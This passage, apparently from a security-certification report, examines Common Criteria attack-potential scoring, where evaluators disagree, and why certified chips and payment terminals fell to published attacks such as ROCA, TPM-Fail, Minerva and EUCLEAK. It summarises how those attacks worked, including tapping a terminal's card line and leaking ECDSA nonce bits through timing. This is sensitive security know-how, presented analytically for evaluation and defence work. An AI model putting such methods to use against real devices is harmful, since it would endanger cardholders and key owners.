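ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes a separate scale for devices such as payment terminals, whose housing detects tampering. Its *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) also scores identification and exploitation separately, but it keeps the window of opportunity as a factor because an attacker working on a terminal in a shop risks detection. It rates access for less than an hour as easy and access for less than a day as moderate.

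The condition of the samples matters more for payment terminals than for smartcards. A terminal without its final software adds 1 point in each phase, one with working software 2 and one ready for real payments 4. If an attack needs several terminals, evaluators multiply these points, by 1.5 for two and by up to 5 for more than ten. They count time in working hours, so they divide the time that equipment runs unattended by three, since a machine can work 24 hours a day and a person only eight.

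In another invented example, an expert with specialised equipment takes four days to find an attack on a terminal. A proficient person with the script can then repeat it in six hours on a terminal in a shop.

| Factor | Smartcard scale | Security-box scale |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 + 3 | 2 + 2 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 2 + 1 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 0 + 0 | 2 + 4 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
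| Window of opportunity | No such factor | 0 + 3 |
| Sum | 19 | 23 |
| The product resists | Basic | Enhanced-Basic |

On the security-box scale, Basic starts at 14 points, Enhanced-Basic at 16, Moderate at 25 and High at 35. The terminal gets a higher level there because the scale gives more points for needing a working terminal and for hours in the shop, although it gives fewer for expertise. The two scales share level names, but the same name does not necessarily mean the same effort.

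### Does the smartcard method suit software?

A group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry association, is working on a rating method for software attacks. The group's chair, O'Donoghue (2026), objects in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that laboratories apply the smartcard method to products it was not designed for. His main example is the trusted execution environment, a protected part of a phone's processor that handles secrets such as payment keys.

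Smartcards run fairly simple software, so the method concentrates on physical attacks. Remote attacks matter more for phones, which run complex software and connect to networks. The number of samples mostly reflects chips destroyed in physical attacks, so it means little for a remote one. The prices of microscopes and lasers are a poor guide to how hard it is to build software tools. Developers can patch phones regularly, whereas smartcards are often hard to update. It is unclear how a software-only evaluation should use the scale at all.

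O'Donoghue also objects to how the method handles chains of attacks, and gives as an example an exploit against the trusted execution environment, a protected area on phones with Qualcomm chips. The attacker is assumed to control an ordinary Android process that is allowed to communicate with the protected area. The attacker finds a copy-protection program inside that area, uses a flaw in it to write to memory, and redirects the program to run the attacker's code. The attacker then takes control of the protected area's kernel by changing a table the kernel relies on.

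The chain uses four vulnerabilities, and he rates the identification of each at 6 to 8 points. Each took one expert up to a week or a month, with standard equipment and one device. The published table gives slightly higher ratings of 8 points for a week and 9 for a month.

The smartcard method scores the whole attack path once. Adding the four ratings instead would give 24 to 32 points before exploitation. If each vulnerability took three weeks, the path took twelve, and identification scores 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment, or 11 in total. If a layman can then run the finished script on an ordinary computer within an hour, exploitation adds 2. The total of 13 is below the threshold for Basic. A single vulnerability that took the same expert three weeks would score 11 including exploitation, so needing three more vulnerabilities adds only 2 points.

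A low score is reasonable once the script is public, but it barely reflects how hard the chain was to assemble. O'Donoghue notes that successful remote attacks on trusted execution environments are rare in the field and that almost all of them combine several vulnerabilities. Most single vulnerabilities are not exploitable, and many only cause a crash. These observations support his view that chains are difficult, although the attacks may also be rare because criminals have easier targets.

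His complaint is mainly about the scoring, which has no way to give credit for the number of steps in an attack. The smartcard guidance does describe multi-step attacks. One of its examples combines a memory dump, a malicious application, a confusion between data types and a physical disturbance that defeats the barrier between applications.

Adding up the steps creates a different problem, because the same expert and tools would count several times. ENISA forbids it for security boxes for this reason. Bergé, Furgel and colleagues (2015), in *Addendum to CEM*, propose a compromise for separation kernels, small operating-system cores that keep programs apart. Evaluators add the scores of the partial attacks and then remove the overlaps. Experts and equipment needed for several steps count once, and the time reflects which steps could run in parallel. For the phone, with one expert and one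 set of tools throughout, this would bring the identification score back to about the level of the whole-path method. The two methods' scores would differ more if each step required a different specialist.

Bergé and colleagues also rate software tools, classing commercially available debuggers as standard equipment, the same debuggers with in-house extensions as specialised, and debuggers written in-house as bespoke. Their proposal still has small flaws, such as a score of 30 that falls under both Moderate and High.

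O'Donoghue suggests three levels for software attacks, which rise with the attacker's time, tools and familiarity with the product, but he assigns them no points. He wants to separate general skill in software analysis from experience with a particular developer's products. He also lists "agentic AI" as a new topic under the time an attack takes, but does not propose how to score it.

Despite these objections, laboratories use this method widely because, as O'Donoghue himself says, few others have won acceptance. His own association, GlobalPlatform, also uses it. Its *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), written for chips in internet-connected devices, takes the smartcard values but omits the open-samples factor. For attacks that depend on chance, it adds a rule that the time is how long the attacker needs for a 50% chance of success. The scheme's owners reserve the right to change the table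 if it proves unsuitable for these products.

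## Do different evaluators reach the same score?

Evaluators add up the points by rule but choose each entry by judgement, so two laboratories can score the same attack differently. Few studies, if any, measure how often this happens. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, neighbouring fields that use similar scales, and steps the scheme's members have taken because they doubted one another's results.

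### Where judgement enters

The lowest-scoring attack decides the verdict, so evaluators have to find it before they can score it. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, give an example from the car industry, which uses a scale derived from the CEM. An analyst who knows that a control unit holds a valuable key may go straight to testing whether the chip's power consumption reveals that key. The analyst may then miss a debug port, left open after development, through which anyone with standard tools could read the key.

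Breier and Hou propose a rule that removes some of the guesswork. One attack dominates another if it can do at least as much damage and needs no more of any factor. Evaluators can then set the harder attack aside without scoring it, as long as the easier one remains possible. The rule works only for attacks someone has thought of, and it can't rank an attack that needs more time against one that needs more expertise.

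Evaluators can also disagree about who counts as an expert. In the smartcard guidance, experts adapt complex techniques, while proficient attackers only adjust settings. If someone repeats a published laser attack on a newer chip and has to change the pulse and the order of the steps, one evaluator may call that adjusting settings and another may call it adapting the technique. If they disagree about both phases of the attack, the first gives 4 points for expertise and the second gives 9. That 5-point gap is as wide as the scale's whole Basic range.

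What counts as public can decide a verdict by itself. In his conference slides *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) quotes a passage of the CEM under which evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 need not know specific conference papers or university theses, an exemption the current edition keeps. His example is the buffer overflow, in which overlong input overwrites a program's memory, on Linux systems with and without protections such as a randomised memory layout.

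He gives no scores, but an invented example shows how the result can change. In it, a network device that claims AVA_VAN.2 has such a flaw, and a conference paper explains how to defeat the randomised layout. If the evaluators count the paper as public knowledge, a proficient person can follow it in a week, with easy access and standard equipment. The attack scores 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5 and the device fails. If they assume that attackers at this level don't read such papers, an expert needs a month to work out the technique. The attack then scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11 and the device passes, although real attackers can still read the paper. Ruiz Gualda concludes that evaluators' knowledge has to keep up with the public domain, and he doubts that a laboratory with limited resources can compete with attackers who have free access to the product.

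Leaked documents raise the same problem. If a former employee posts a confidential design document on an obscure forum, one evaluator could still rate it as sensitive, for 7 points, and another as public, for none. That 7-point difference is wider than the range of scores for an Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High rating.

Breier and Hou show how much such assumptions can change a score. They rate an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to defeat a control unit's check on its software, where the unit has no special countermeasures. The first attacker has to develop the method, and later attackers follow a published procedure.

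| Factor | First attacker, own unit | Follower, own unit | Follower in a workshop | Follower without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 27 | 11 | 15 | 21 |
| Range in the CEM | Beyond High | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate | High |

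All four columns use the same unit. The car industry's scale exaggerates the spread a little, because it jumps from 4 points for one month to 17 for anything up to six months. In the CEM, a six-week attack would get 7 points for time and 17 in total. A security target also settles part of the question by describing who has access to the product, but it doesn't settle whether the evaluators know about the published procedure.

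### Who settles a disputed score

A smartcard laboratory has to justify its chosen values in its technical report, and the developer can object before certification. Under the Joint Interpretation Library guidance, the developer, the laboratory and the certification body then discuss the score. If they can't agree, the certification body decides. The laboratory has to tell the certification body about any extra tests that result from an objection.

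This procedure is better at correcting scores that are too low than scores that are too high. Developers have a strong incentive to argue that an attack was harder than the laboratory thought when their product is about to fail, but none to challenge a generous score that let it pass. Buyers would have reason to object to a generous score, but they take no part. Only the certification body remains to catch the error, and it relies heavily on the laboratory's own report. Final scores would therefore tend to be too high even if laboratories erred equally in both directions at first.

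*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) describes another concern, that vendors may pick laboratories that give "easy" evaluations, by charging less, taking less time or being less thorough. Even an honest laboratory that rounds up wherever the table leaves room will probably keep more customers than a competitor that rounds down.

Oversight only partly solves the problem. Ferreira and colleagues interviewed someone who supervises laboratories, who said that without design evidence a supervisor may be unable to tell a sound argument from a wrong one. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) quotes a critic named Shapiro, who faulted the US scheme for lacking a feedback loop and said he had seen no evidence that it was worth the time and resources. Without such a loop, a laboratory that scores too generously may never find out.

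### What is known about agreement

Ferreira and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists. Ten worked with the Common Criteria: developers, evaluators, a supervisor of laboratories and a policymaker. Some of them described differences between American and European practice, and four said that consistency was especially hard to reach for complex products and for evaluations against an EAL. The other eight worked with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, and were much more positive. One of them saw evaluators in different countries "as doing the same things".

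Aviation evaluators hold yearly workshops and publish position papers to keep their practice aligned, which may explain part of the difference. Their task is also easier because they can check which lines of code the tests executed, whereas nobody can measure an attacker's effort as directly.

The interviews record impressions from a small group and can't show how often laboratories disagree, or by how many points. A proper test would have several laboratories score the same attacks on the same product, and compare the scores before anyone conferred. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026) studies scores but doesn't compare evaluators. The three work at Italy's national cybersecurity agency, which has its own laboratory, and they used only vulnerabilities found by a single evaluator because they expected different evaluators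 to interpret the factors differently.

There is evidence of disagreement in neighbouring fields too. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, engineers at a car-parts supplier described their first months using the industry's risk method. According to Breier and Hou's summary, they found that the attack-potential scale gave inconsistent results that often didn't reflect reality, and that analysts interpreted the window of opportunity very differently. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, is supposed to give comparable scores across evaluators. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work suggesting that it may not.

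These findings may overstate the problem for smartcards, where laboratories share a catalogue of attacks and certification bodies review the scores. They probably apply better to a new type of product, which has no such community.

### Fixing the tests in advance

The scheme's members have responded mainly by leaving evaluators less to decide. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), a guide to the changes in CC:2022, lists two approaches to evaluation among the major new concepts. In the attack-based approach, evaluators search for attacks and score them. In the specification-based approach, a protection profile and its supporting documents also set the tests that evaluators must perform for that type of product.

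The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), has moved to specification-based evaluation. The change was under way by 2012, and by 2019, according to Ferreira and colleagues, the scheme accepted only products that strictly conformed to an approved profile. US profiles no longer let developers choose an assurance level.

One interviewee, a policymaker, said that reviewing source code was risky for vendors and expensive for laboratories, and had not produced consistent results, so the policymakers decided to prescribe the exact tests. They also wanted to cut evaluations from years to months. A reader who commented on atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) gave a similar explanation, saying evaluations were so slow that products were no longer on sale by the time they were certified.

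CC:2022 has a strict form of conformance to a protection profile, called exact conformance. The security target has to state the same threats, objectives and functional requirements as the profile, and the developer can only fill in the choices that the profile leaves open. Buyers can compare two firewalls more easily if both have passed the same tests. But a developer who has built in stronger protection can't add it to the claim, or claim resistance to a stronger attacker than the profile specifies.

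Gerald Krummeck, who headed atsec's German laboratory, objected in the 2012 post that an evaluation reduced to a checklist has no value, because no list can cover the differences between products of the same type. He compared evaluators to judges, who may reach different verdicts on the same case as long as they give reasons that a higher court can examine. His company sells expert judgement, so he had an interest in the outcome. His argument is still strong for attacks, because opponents can read a published list of tests and try something that isn't on it.

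Specification-based evaluations haven't eliminated attack scoring either. The Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC, 2025) writes the tests for products such as routers and says they should make results comparable and repeatable. Evaluators follow set instructions for each requirement, search prescribed public sources for known flaws and examine further flaws the community has listed. They also have to come up with suspected flaws of their own, partly with testing tools they choose.

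If such a flaw is real and an attacker of Basic potential could exploit it, the developer has to fix it. If the developer, the evaluators and the certification body agree that exploiting it takes a stronger attacker, they can leave it as a residual vulnerability. The certification body settles any disagreement about the attack potential, much as it does for smartcards. The public report states that the evaluators did their own search for flaws, but not how many they found or what those flaws were. The buyer therefore can't see the part of the analysis that depends most on judgement.

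Members have also limited how far they rely on one another's results. Krummeck took the 2012 plans as a sign that some countries no longer trusted foreign certificates at levels they had previously accepted. The current international arrangement limits recognition to EAL2, or EAL4 with a jointly developed profile, which correspond to attackers of Basic and Enhanced-Basic potential respectively.

A claim about a Moderate or High attacker has to be recognised under another arrangement. In 2022 the only other one was that of SOG-IS, the European group whose experts wrote the smartcard guidance. Fewer countries have therefore recognised verdicts about strong attackers than about weak ones. The verdicts about strong attackers depend on estimates of months of work and rare skills.

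### Can a formula replace the evaluator?

Malacario and colleagues propose to calculate the level of attack potential from CVSS. Their motive is workload. Under the EU scheme, the holder of a certificate should have every newly published vulnerability that may affect the product assessed, and more than 40,000 vulnerabilities appeared in 2024. Most already have a CVSS score, part of which describes how easy they are to exploit:

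E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on where the attacker has to be, from 0.85 for anywhere on a network to 0.2 for physical access. C is 0.77 for a simple attack and 0.44 for a complex one. P and U are both 0.85 if the attacker needs no privileges and no help from a user, and lower otherwise. E ranges from about 0.12 to 3.89. Since easier attacks need less potential, Malacario and colleagues draw a straight line from 24 points at the lowest E to 0 at the highest:

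points ≈ 24.77 − 6.37 × E

The line gave the same level as an evaluator for 12 of 20 vulnerabilities the evaluator had already scored, overestimated four and underestimated four. Even if the 20 were a random sample, a 60% match would be compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 80%. A second line, fitted to the data by regression, also matched 12 but could never produce a High rating.

Overestimating attack potential makes an attack look too hard for the attacker in the claim, so a flaw that the attacker could exploit would count as residual and nobody would have to fix it. The paper treats overestimates as the less serious error because at worst an evaluator would check a flaw that turns out to be residual, but that happens with an underestimate.

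Raters could disagree about the attack on the invented office router, whose login page lets in anyone on the office network who sends an overlong request. The attack scored 11 points, or Enhanced-Basic, under Common Criteria. A rater using CVSS has to decide whether the attacker must be on the same local network or could be anywhere, and whether the attack is complex. One rater might call it simple because anyone can send a long request, while another might call it complex because it works only if the router's memory happens to be laid out in a certain way.

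| Rater's choices | E | Points | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a network, simple | 3.89 | 0.0 | Basic |
| Anywhere on a network, complex | 2.22 | 10.6 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Same local network, simple | 2.84 | 6.7 | Basic |
| Same local network, complex | 1.62 | 14.4 | Moderate |

The formula always gives the same result for the same inputs, but raters still choose the inputs. A single choice between "simple" and "complex" can now move the router's result by two levels, from failing every component to passing AVA_VAN.3. Malacario and colleagues ask for a user guide so that evaluators interpret the CVSS and attack-potential factors in the same way.

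The formula also contains judgements that raters cannot correct. The highest E for an attack that needs physical access is 0.91, or about 19 points, at the border between Moderate and High. The open debug port in a car's control unit would therefore get about 19 points, although Breier and Hou score it at 3 or 4 for someone with their own unit. CVSS has no input for the security of the site, and Malacario and colleagues find no direct equivalent in CVSS for the window of opportunity.

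Breier and Hou suggest a different way to limit discretion. Until there is evidence that a component resists a physical attack, analysts rate the attack with fixed reference values for unprotected hardware. In less serious cases, an evaluation summary from the supplier or a third party counts as evidence. If the possible harm is major and a successful attack would affect other vehicles or defeat a check that other protections depend on, analysts need test results they can review. A description of the countermeasures does not count as evidence in either case. Analysts still have to decide whether the evidence fits the component, but they cannot assume without evidence that the attack is hard.

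## Have certified products resisted the attackers they were rated against?

Outside researchers have taken secrets from some certified chips with less effort than the claimed level implies. But a working attack does not by itself prove a rating wrong, because it may lie outside the claim or count as a residual vulnerability.

### Payment terminals and a paperclip

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined two PIN entry devices common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. These devices read payment cards and take customers' PINs. Both models had passed an evaluation by Visa. A terminal could pass if it would detect a PIN-stealing bug, if planting one would take more than ten hours or cost over $25,000, or if defeating its tamper detection would cost over $25,000 per device. The Ingenico had also passed a "Common Criteria" evaluation for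 APACS, the British banks' trade association.

In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson describe buying terminals online for under $20 each and tapping the line that carries data between card and terminal. On the Ingenico, they reached the line by pushing a bent paperclip through a hole in the wall of the compartment for optional expansion cards. On the Dione, they drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and inserted a 4 cm needle. The data on the line were unencrypted and contained the PIN and enough card details to make a magnetic-strip copy. Attaching the tap takes minutes with some practice, and the researchers repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop. They estimate that recording the data requires a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment and some experience of digital design.

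Neither approval was withdrawn. APACS had approved the Ingenico on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory it would not name. APACS replied that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that acted as the national certification body, said the terminal had only been "evaluated" under Common Criteria and never "certified", so no certification body had checked the laboratory's work. The distinction was easy to miss. One of the researchers had seen expert witnesses for the banks rely in court on a terminal being "certified".

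The case therefore counts against an unsupervised use of the Common Criteria name, and only indirectly against Common Criteria certificates. The cause is also unclear. The laboratory may have missed the paperclip attack, or found it and overestimated its cost, and outsiders cannot tell which because the report is secret. The requirement may also have been impossible to meet. Drimer and colleagues describe a thin circuit, which they had not built, that a criminal could slide into the card slot to tap the same line, and they doubt that any cheap, compact terminal could prevent this.

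### Weak keys from certified chips

RSA, a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures, relies on two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. Their product *N* is public, and the method is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from it. In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that a software library from the chip maker Infineon generated primes of a special form:

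p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

*M* is a known number, the product of at least the first several dozen primes, and only *k* and *a* are secret. For a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits, but *k* has only 37 bits and *a* has 62, so the library chose each prime from about 2^99 candidates. An attacker can guess *a* and calculate *k* with Don Coppersmith's method, which recovers a whole prime from partial information about it. Trying every *a* would take too long. The researchers' main step was to replace *M* with one of its smaller divisors, which left enough information for Coppersmith's method and reduced the number of guesses to a practical level.

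The attack, known as ROCA, needs only the public key and no contact with the chip. In the worst case, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 97 days on one processor core, or $76 of rented computing, and breaking a 2048-bit key takes 141 years, or $40,305. The average time and cost are half as much, and an attacker can divide the work among many computers. Breaking 4096-bit keys remained far from practical. Anyone can check in microseconds whether a public key came from the faulty library.

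The library was in devices certified at EAL5+, including identity cards and passports, and had been in use since at least 2012. Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. In a random sample of Estonian identity cards, more than half of those held by ordinary citizens had vulnerable keys. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the cards on 3 November 2017 and replaced their digital certificates.

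### Secrets that leak through timing

Several later attacks exploited ECDSA, another signature method. For each signature the chip chooses a fresh secret number, *k*, and publishes two values, *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* can calculate the long-term private key *d* from one signature:

d = r⁻¹ × (k × s − h) mod N

Here *h* is the digest of the signed message and *N* is a public constant. Even a few bits of *k* from each of several signatures can be enough, so the time a chip spends on calculations with *k* must not depend on the value of *k*.

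*TPM-FAIL* (2019) describes an attack of this kind on a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores keys for a computer. The STMicroelectronics module was certified at EAL4+. The researchers recovered keys by timing signatures, with and without administrator rights, and stress that the attack can work remotely. In the same year, other researchers published Minerva, a group of timing attacks that also affected a certified smartcard, the Athena IDProtect. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the card used a separately certified cryptographic library with two sets of functions. The library's security target describes one set as secure and the other as fast but unprotected against power analysis. The card probably called the fast functions by mistake.

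In 2021 the French company NinjaLab extracted a cryptographic key from Google's Titan security key, a small device for signing in to online accounts. The attack took about ten hours with the device and then six hours of computation. The device's NXP chip family had last been certified in 2015, according to Roche's *EUCLEAK* slides. NinjaLab used public certification reports to find similar NXP cards to practise on.

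NinjaLab's next target was the YubiKey 5, a competing device with an Infineon chip. Roche (2024) found in *EUCLEAK* that one step in the chip's signature calculation varied in duration. That step computes the inverse of *k* with the extended Euclidean algorithm, whose sequence of operations depends on the numbers it processes. Infineon had hidden *k* by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was short enough for an attacker to try every possibility. Before moving to the YubiKey, Roche studied the chip on a cheap Feitian card that let him load his own programs and choose the keys, much as a laboratory does with open samples.

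The project lasted two years, with long pauses. The finished attack needs a few minutes of measurements with the YubiKey's plastic case open and about 24 hours of computation, which Roche thinks further work could cut to under an hour. The measuring equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey he also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he is confident the cheaper setup would have been enough. The flaw had existed for 14 years, during which Infineon's chips and library passed about 80 evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the others.

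### How would these attacks score?

The table gives rough, illustrative scores on the smartcard scale, based on the published details, with identification first and exploitation second. The ROCA estimate assumes that the attacker rents enough computers to break a 2048-bit key within a week. The low estimate for EUCLEAK assumes one expert, the €10,000 equipment and the faster computation. The high estimate assumes several kinds of expert, more than four months of work and the expensive oscilloscope, and that repeating the attack also takes an expert.

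| Factor | ROCA, 2048-bit key | EUCLEAK, low estimate | EUCLEAK, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 6 + 4 | 5 + 0 | 6 + 4 |
| Expertise | 7 + 2 | 5 + 2 | 7 + 4 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 1 + 4 | 1 + 2 | 3 + 4 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 24 | 15 | 28 |
| The product resists | Enhanced-Basic | No rating | Moderate |

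AVA_VAN.5 requires any successful attack to rate at least 31 points. Every estimate for the two flaws is lower, so a laboratory that had found either one in a chip claiming this level should have failed the chip. The 13-point spread for EUCLEAK shows again how much a rating depends on the evaluator. The spread matters most for the TPMs, which claimed AVA_VAN.4. At that level, the flaw would have been a residual vulnerability if rated at 28 points, and the TPMs would have passed.

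Two years of intermittent research add at most 6 points to an attack's score on this scale, and an attack that requires no secret design documents or scarce samples is unlikely to reach 31 points. AVA_VAN.5 is therefore a demanding threshold for a chip that anyone can buy and study. These chips would have rated poorly on the scale if anyone had scored the right attack.

### Why the ratings failed

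| Case | Claim | What the attack needed | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenico terminal | Evaluated for APACS, not certified | Paperclip, minutes at the terminal | Attack missed or its cost overestimated |
| ROCA | Devices certified at EAL5+ | Public key, rented computers | Flaw missed, partly new technique |
| TPM-Fail | EAL4+ | Timing of signatures | Flaw missed |
| Minerva | Certified card and library | Timing of signatures | Unprotected functions used in the card |
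| Titan | Chip last certified in 2015 | Ten hours with the device, six of computation | Flaw missed or attack methods improved |
| EUCLEAK | AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 | Minutes with the device, about €10,000 of equipment | Flaw missed, partly new technique |

An attack outside the evaluated scope counts against the security target and the people who relied on it, because nobody scored the attack. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose report assumed that attackers could not connect anything to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably did not test the network interface, where a buyer would expect an attack. In Minerva, a related case, the library's own security target described the fast functions as unprotected, but the evaluation of the card apparently did not catch that the card used them.

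Overlooked flaws are the most damaging kind for a bounded-adversary claim because they count against the evaluators' search, on which the claim rests. The 80 evaluations in the EUCLEAK case were not independent. Many concerned new versions of the same chips, and laboratories that share a catalogue of attacks are also likely to share its gaps. If the evaluations had been independent and each had even a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would have been 0.9^80, or about 0.02%. Repeating an evaluation in this way adds much less assurance than an independent evaluation would.

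Drimer and colleagues propose paying outsiders to look for vulnerabilities too. For products the public is forced to rely on, certification bodies would pay $10,000 for each vulnerability at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4, so that they lose money when a laboratory they supervise is careless.

A certificate may have been right when the certification body issued it if the attack technique did not yet exist. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a post by the security company RSA, defends Infineon on these grounds, saying that the flaw was subtle and had only recently come to light. The defence is partly sound, because Nemec and colleagues had to extend Coppersmith's old method, and Roche believes that nobody had previously attacked the ordinary extended Euclidean algorithm through side channels. However, both flaws left signs that an evaluator could have objected to without knowing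 how to complete the attack. Infineon's keys had an uneven statistical distribution, and the duration of its calculation on *k* visibly varied. Researchers had known since 2001 that a few leaked bits of *k* could reveal the key.

An attack that evaluators found but scored as harder than it proved to be would be direct evidence against the scale, or at least against the way they applied it. None of these cases clearly documents one. Laboratories do not publish the attacks they scored, so outsiders cannot compare a laboratory's estimate with what attackers later needed. The known failures are therefore useful mainly as evidence about the search for attacks, and offer little evidence on whether the point values are right.

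Published attacks also can't show how often certified products fail, because researchers choose famous products and publish when they succeed. If Roche had not reopened his project in 2024, outsiders would have seen no sign of the flaw, just as they see no sign of attempts that failed because a chip was strong.

### What a larger sample shows

To study the scheme as a whole, Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and linked them to the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws. Their program matched certified products to database records by vendor, name and version. Two of the researchers checked the links for 100 certificates and found that 89% were correct.

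They found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. The program could match only 684 certificates, or 13%, to any product in the database, and it could not find vulnerabilities for the rest, so the result doesn't show that the other 93% resisted attack. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. Evaluators could in principle have found the other 41%, which were already public, although the developer may have fixed some and others may lie outside the TOE.

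The researchers then tested whether products that met stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They counted only vulnerabilities published while the certificate was valid and measured severity by CVSS score. The table shows some of the rank correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. A negative value means that stricter requirements were associated with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

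| Requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |

A higher EAL made no detectable difference to the number of vulnerabilities, and a higher AVA_VAN level made very little. The relationship with severity is clearer, but AVA_VAN still accounts for only about 12% of the variation in severity ranks. The severity figures also cover far fewer products, because only products with known vulnerabilities have a severity to average. The published p-values imply a sample of roughly 190, compared with more than 2,600 for the vulnerability counts in the AVA_VAN row.

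It's doubtful that stricter vulnerability analysis caused the milder flaws. Configuration management, which is how a developer tracks versions and documents, correlates just as strongly with severity. Both may reflect something else, such as a careful developer or a simple type of product. Popular products also attract more researchers, who report more flaws. The program ignores the boundary of the target of evaluation, so it can link a certificate to a flaw in a part that nobody evaluated.

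The study also excludes smartcards, the products for which attack potential matters most, because that industry seldom reports flaws to the public database. The data contained only two distinct smartcard vulnerabilities, ROCA and the Titan flaw, which together affected 23 certificates. The study also didn't score vulnerabilities for attack potential, so a residual vulnerability counts against a product even though its certificate is correct. The correlations therefore cannot confirm or refute a claim that a product resists attackers up to a given level.

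### How long a certificate remains reliable

Defenders of the affected products often point to the effort an attack takes. Yubico replied to EUCLEAK that an attacker needs physical access, detailed knowledge of the targeted account and specialised hardware, according to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*. heise's *Yubikey cloning attack* gives the flaw a CVSS score of 4.9 out of 10, a medium risk. Roche agrees that signing in with a vulnerable YubiKey is still safer than signing in without one.

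This is good advice for users, but it doesn't justify the chip's AVA_VAN.5 rating, because the smartcard scale already assumes the attacker has the device and counts the equipment they need. The argument also fails for ROCA and TPM-Fail, which don't require physical possession.

A second reply is that a certificate applies only as of its date. This is fair for the Titan key, whose chip had last been certified six years before the attack. It is weaker for EUCLEAK, because the flaw was already in the library when laboratories examined it, and certification bodies kept issuing certificates until 2024. *TPM-FAIL* recommends that evaluation evolve continuously, because side-channel attacks develop quickly.

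A fix can protect new products while leaving existing ones vulnerable. Roche informed Infineon, Yubico and the German and French certification bodies in April 2024, and by late July Infineon had tested a patch that uses a longer random number. Yubico had meanwhile switched to its own library in firmware 5.7. YubiKey firmware cannot be updated, so owners of older keys remain exposed. Infineon offered Roche a patched chip to test, but he left the check to the evaluation laboratories because they can read the source code. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the security company NCC Group's effort to reproduce the attack.

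A certificate's status is a poor guide to whether the product has known flaws. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, which suggests early withdrawal, but only two had a known vulnerability. The public record does not explain why a certificate ended. Developers can have minor changes approved in a maintenance update without a new evaluation, and the researchers read 25 such updates that followed a known vulnerability. One, issued three years after the product was first certified, dealt with three flaws that were already public before that certification. Another only changed the user guide so that a vulnerable feature stayed switched off. In several, the flaw was described as outside the TOE, and the reasons were given in a confidential report.

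Warnings can also fail to reach the owners of products built on a certified part. In June 2017 an Austrian provider sent EU members a notice about the ROCA flaw that named two affected products and the company that had built them, but not Infineon. Estonia's identity card used a different certified chip with the same library, and its government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before local elections with electronic voting. Janovsky and colleagues later searched for the library's version and for references between certificates. They linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16.

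The EU scheme (EUCC) now regulates these steps in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482. A certificate is valid for at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. A holder that learns of a possible vulnerability must analyse its effect on the product, including the attack potential needed to exploit it. The holder must report to the certification body and inform the holders of certificates that depend on the product. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder does not remedy the problem. When a product is unchanged but attacks have improved, a laboratory can reassess it by repeating the affected parts of the evaluation, above all the vulnerability analysis. Major changes to a product require a new evaluation.

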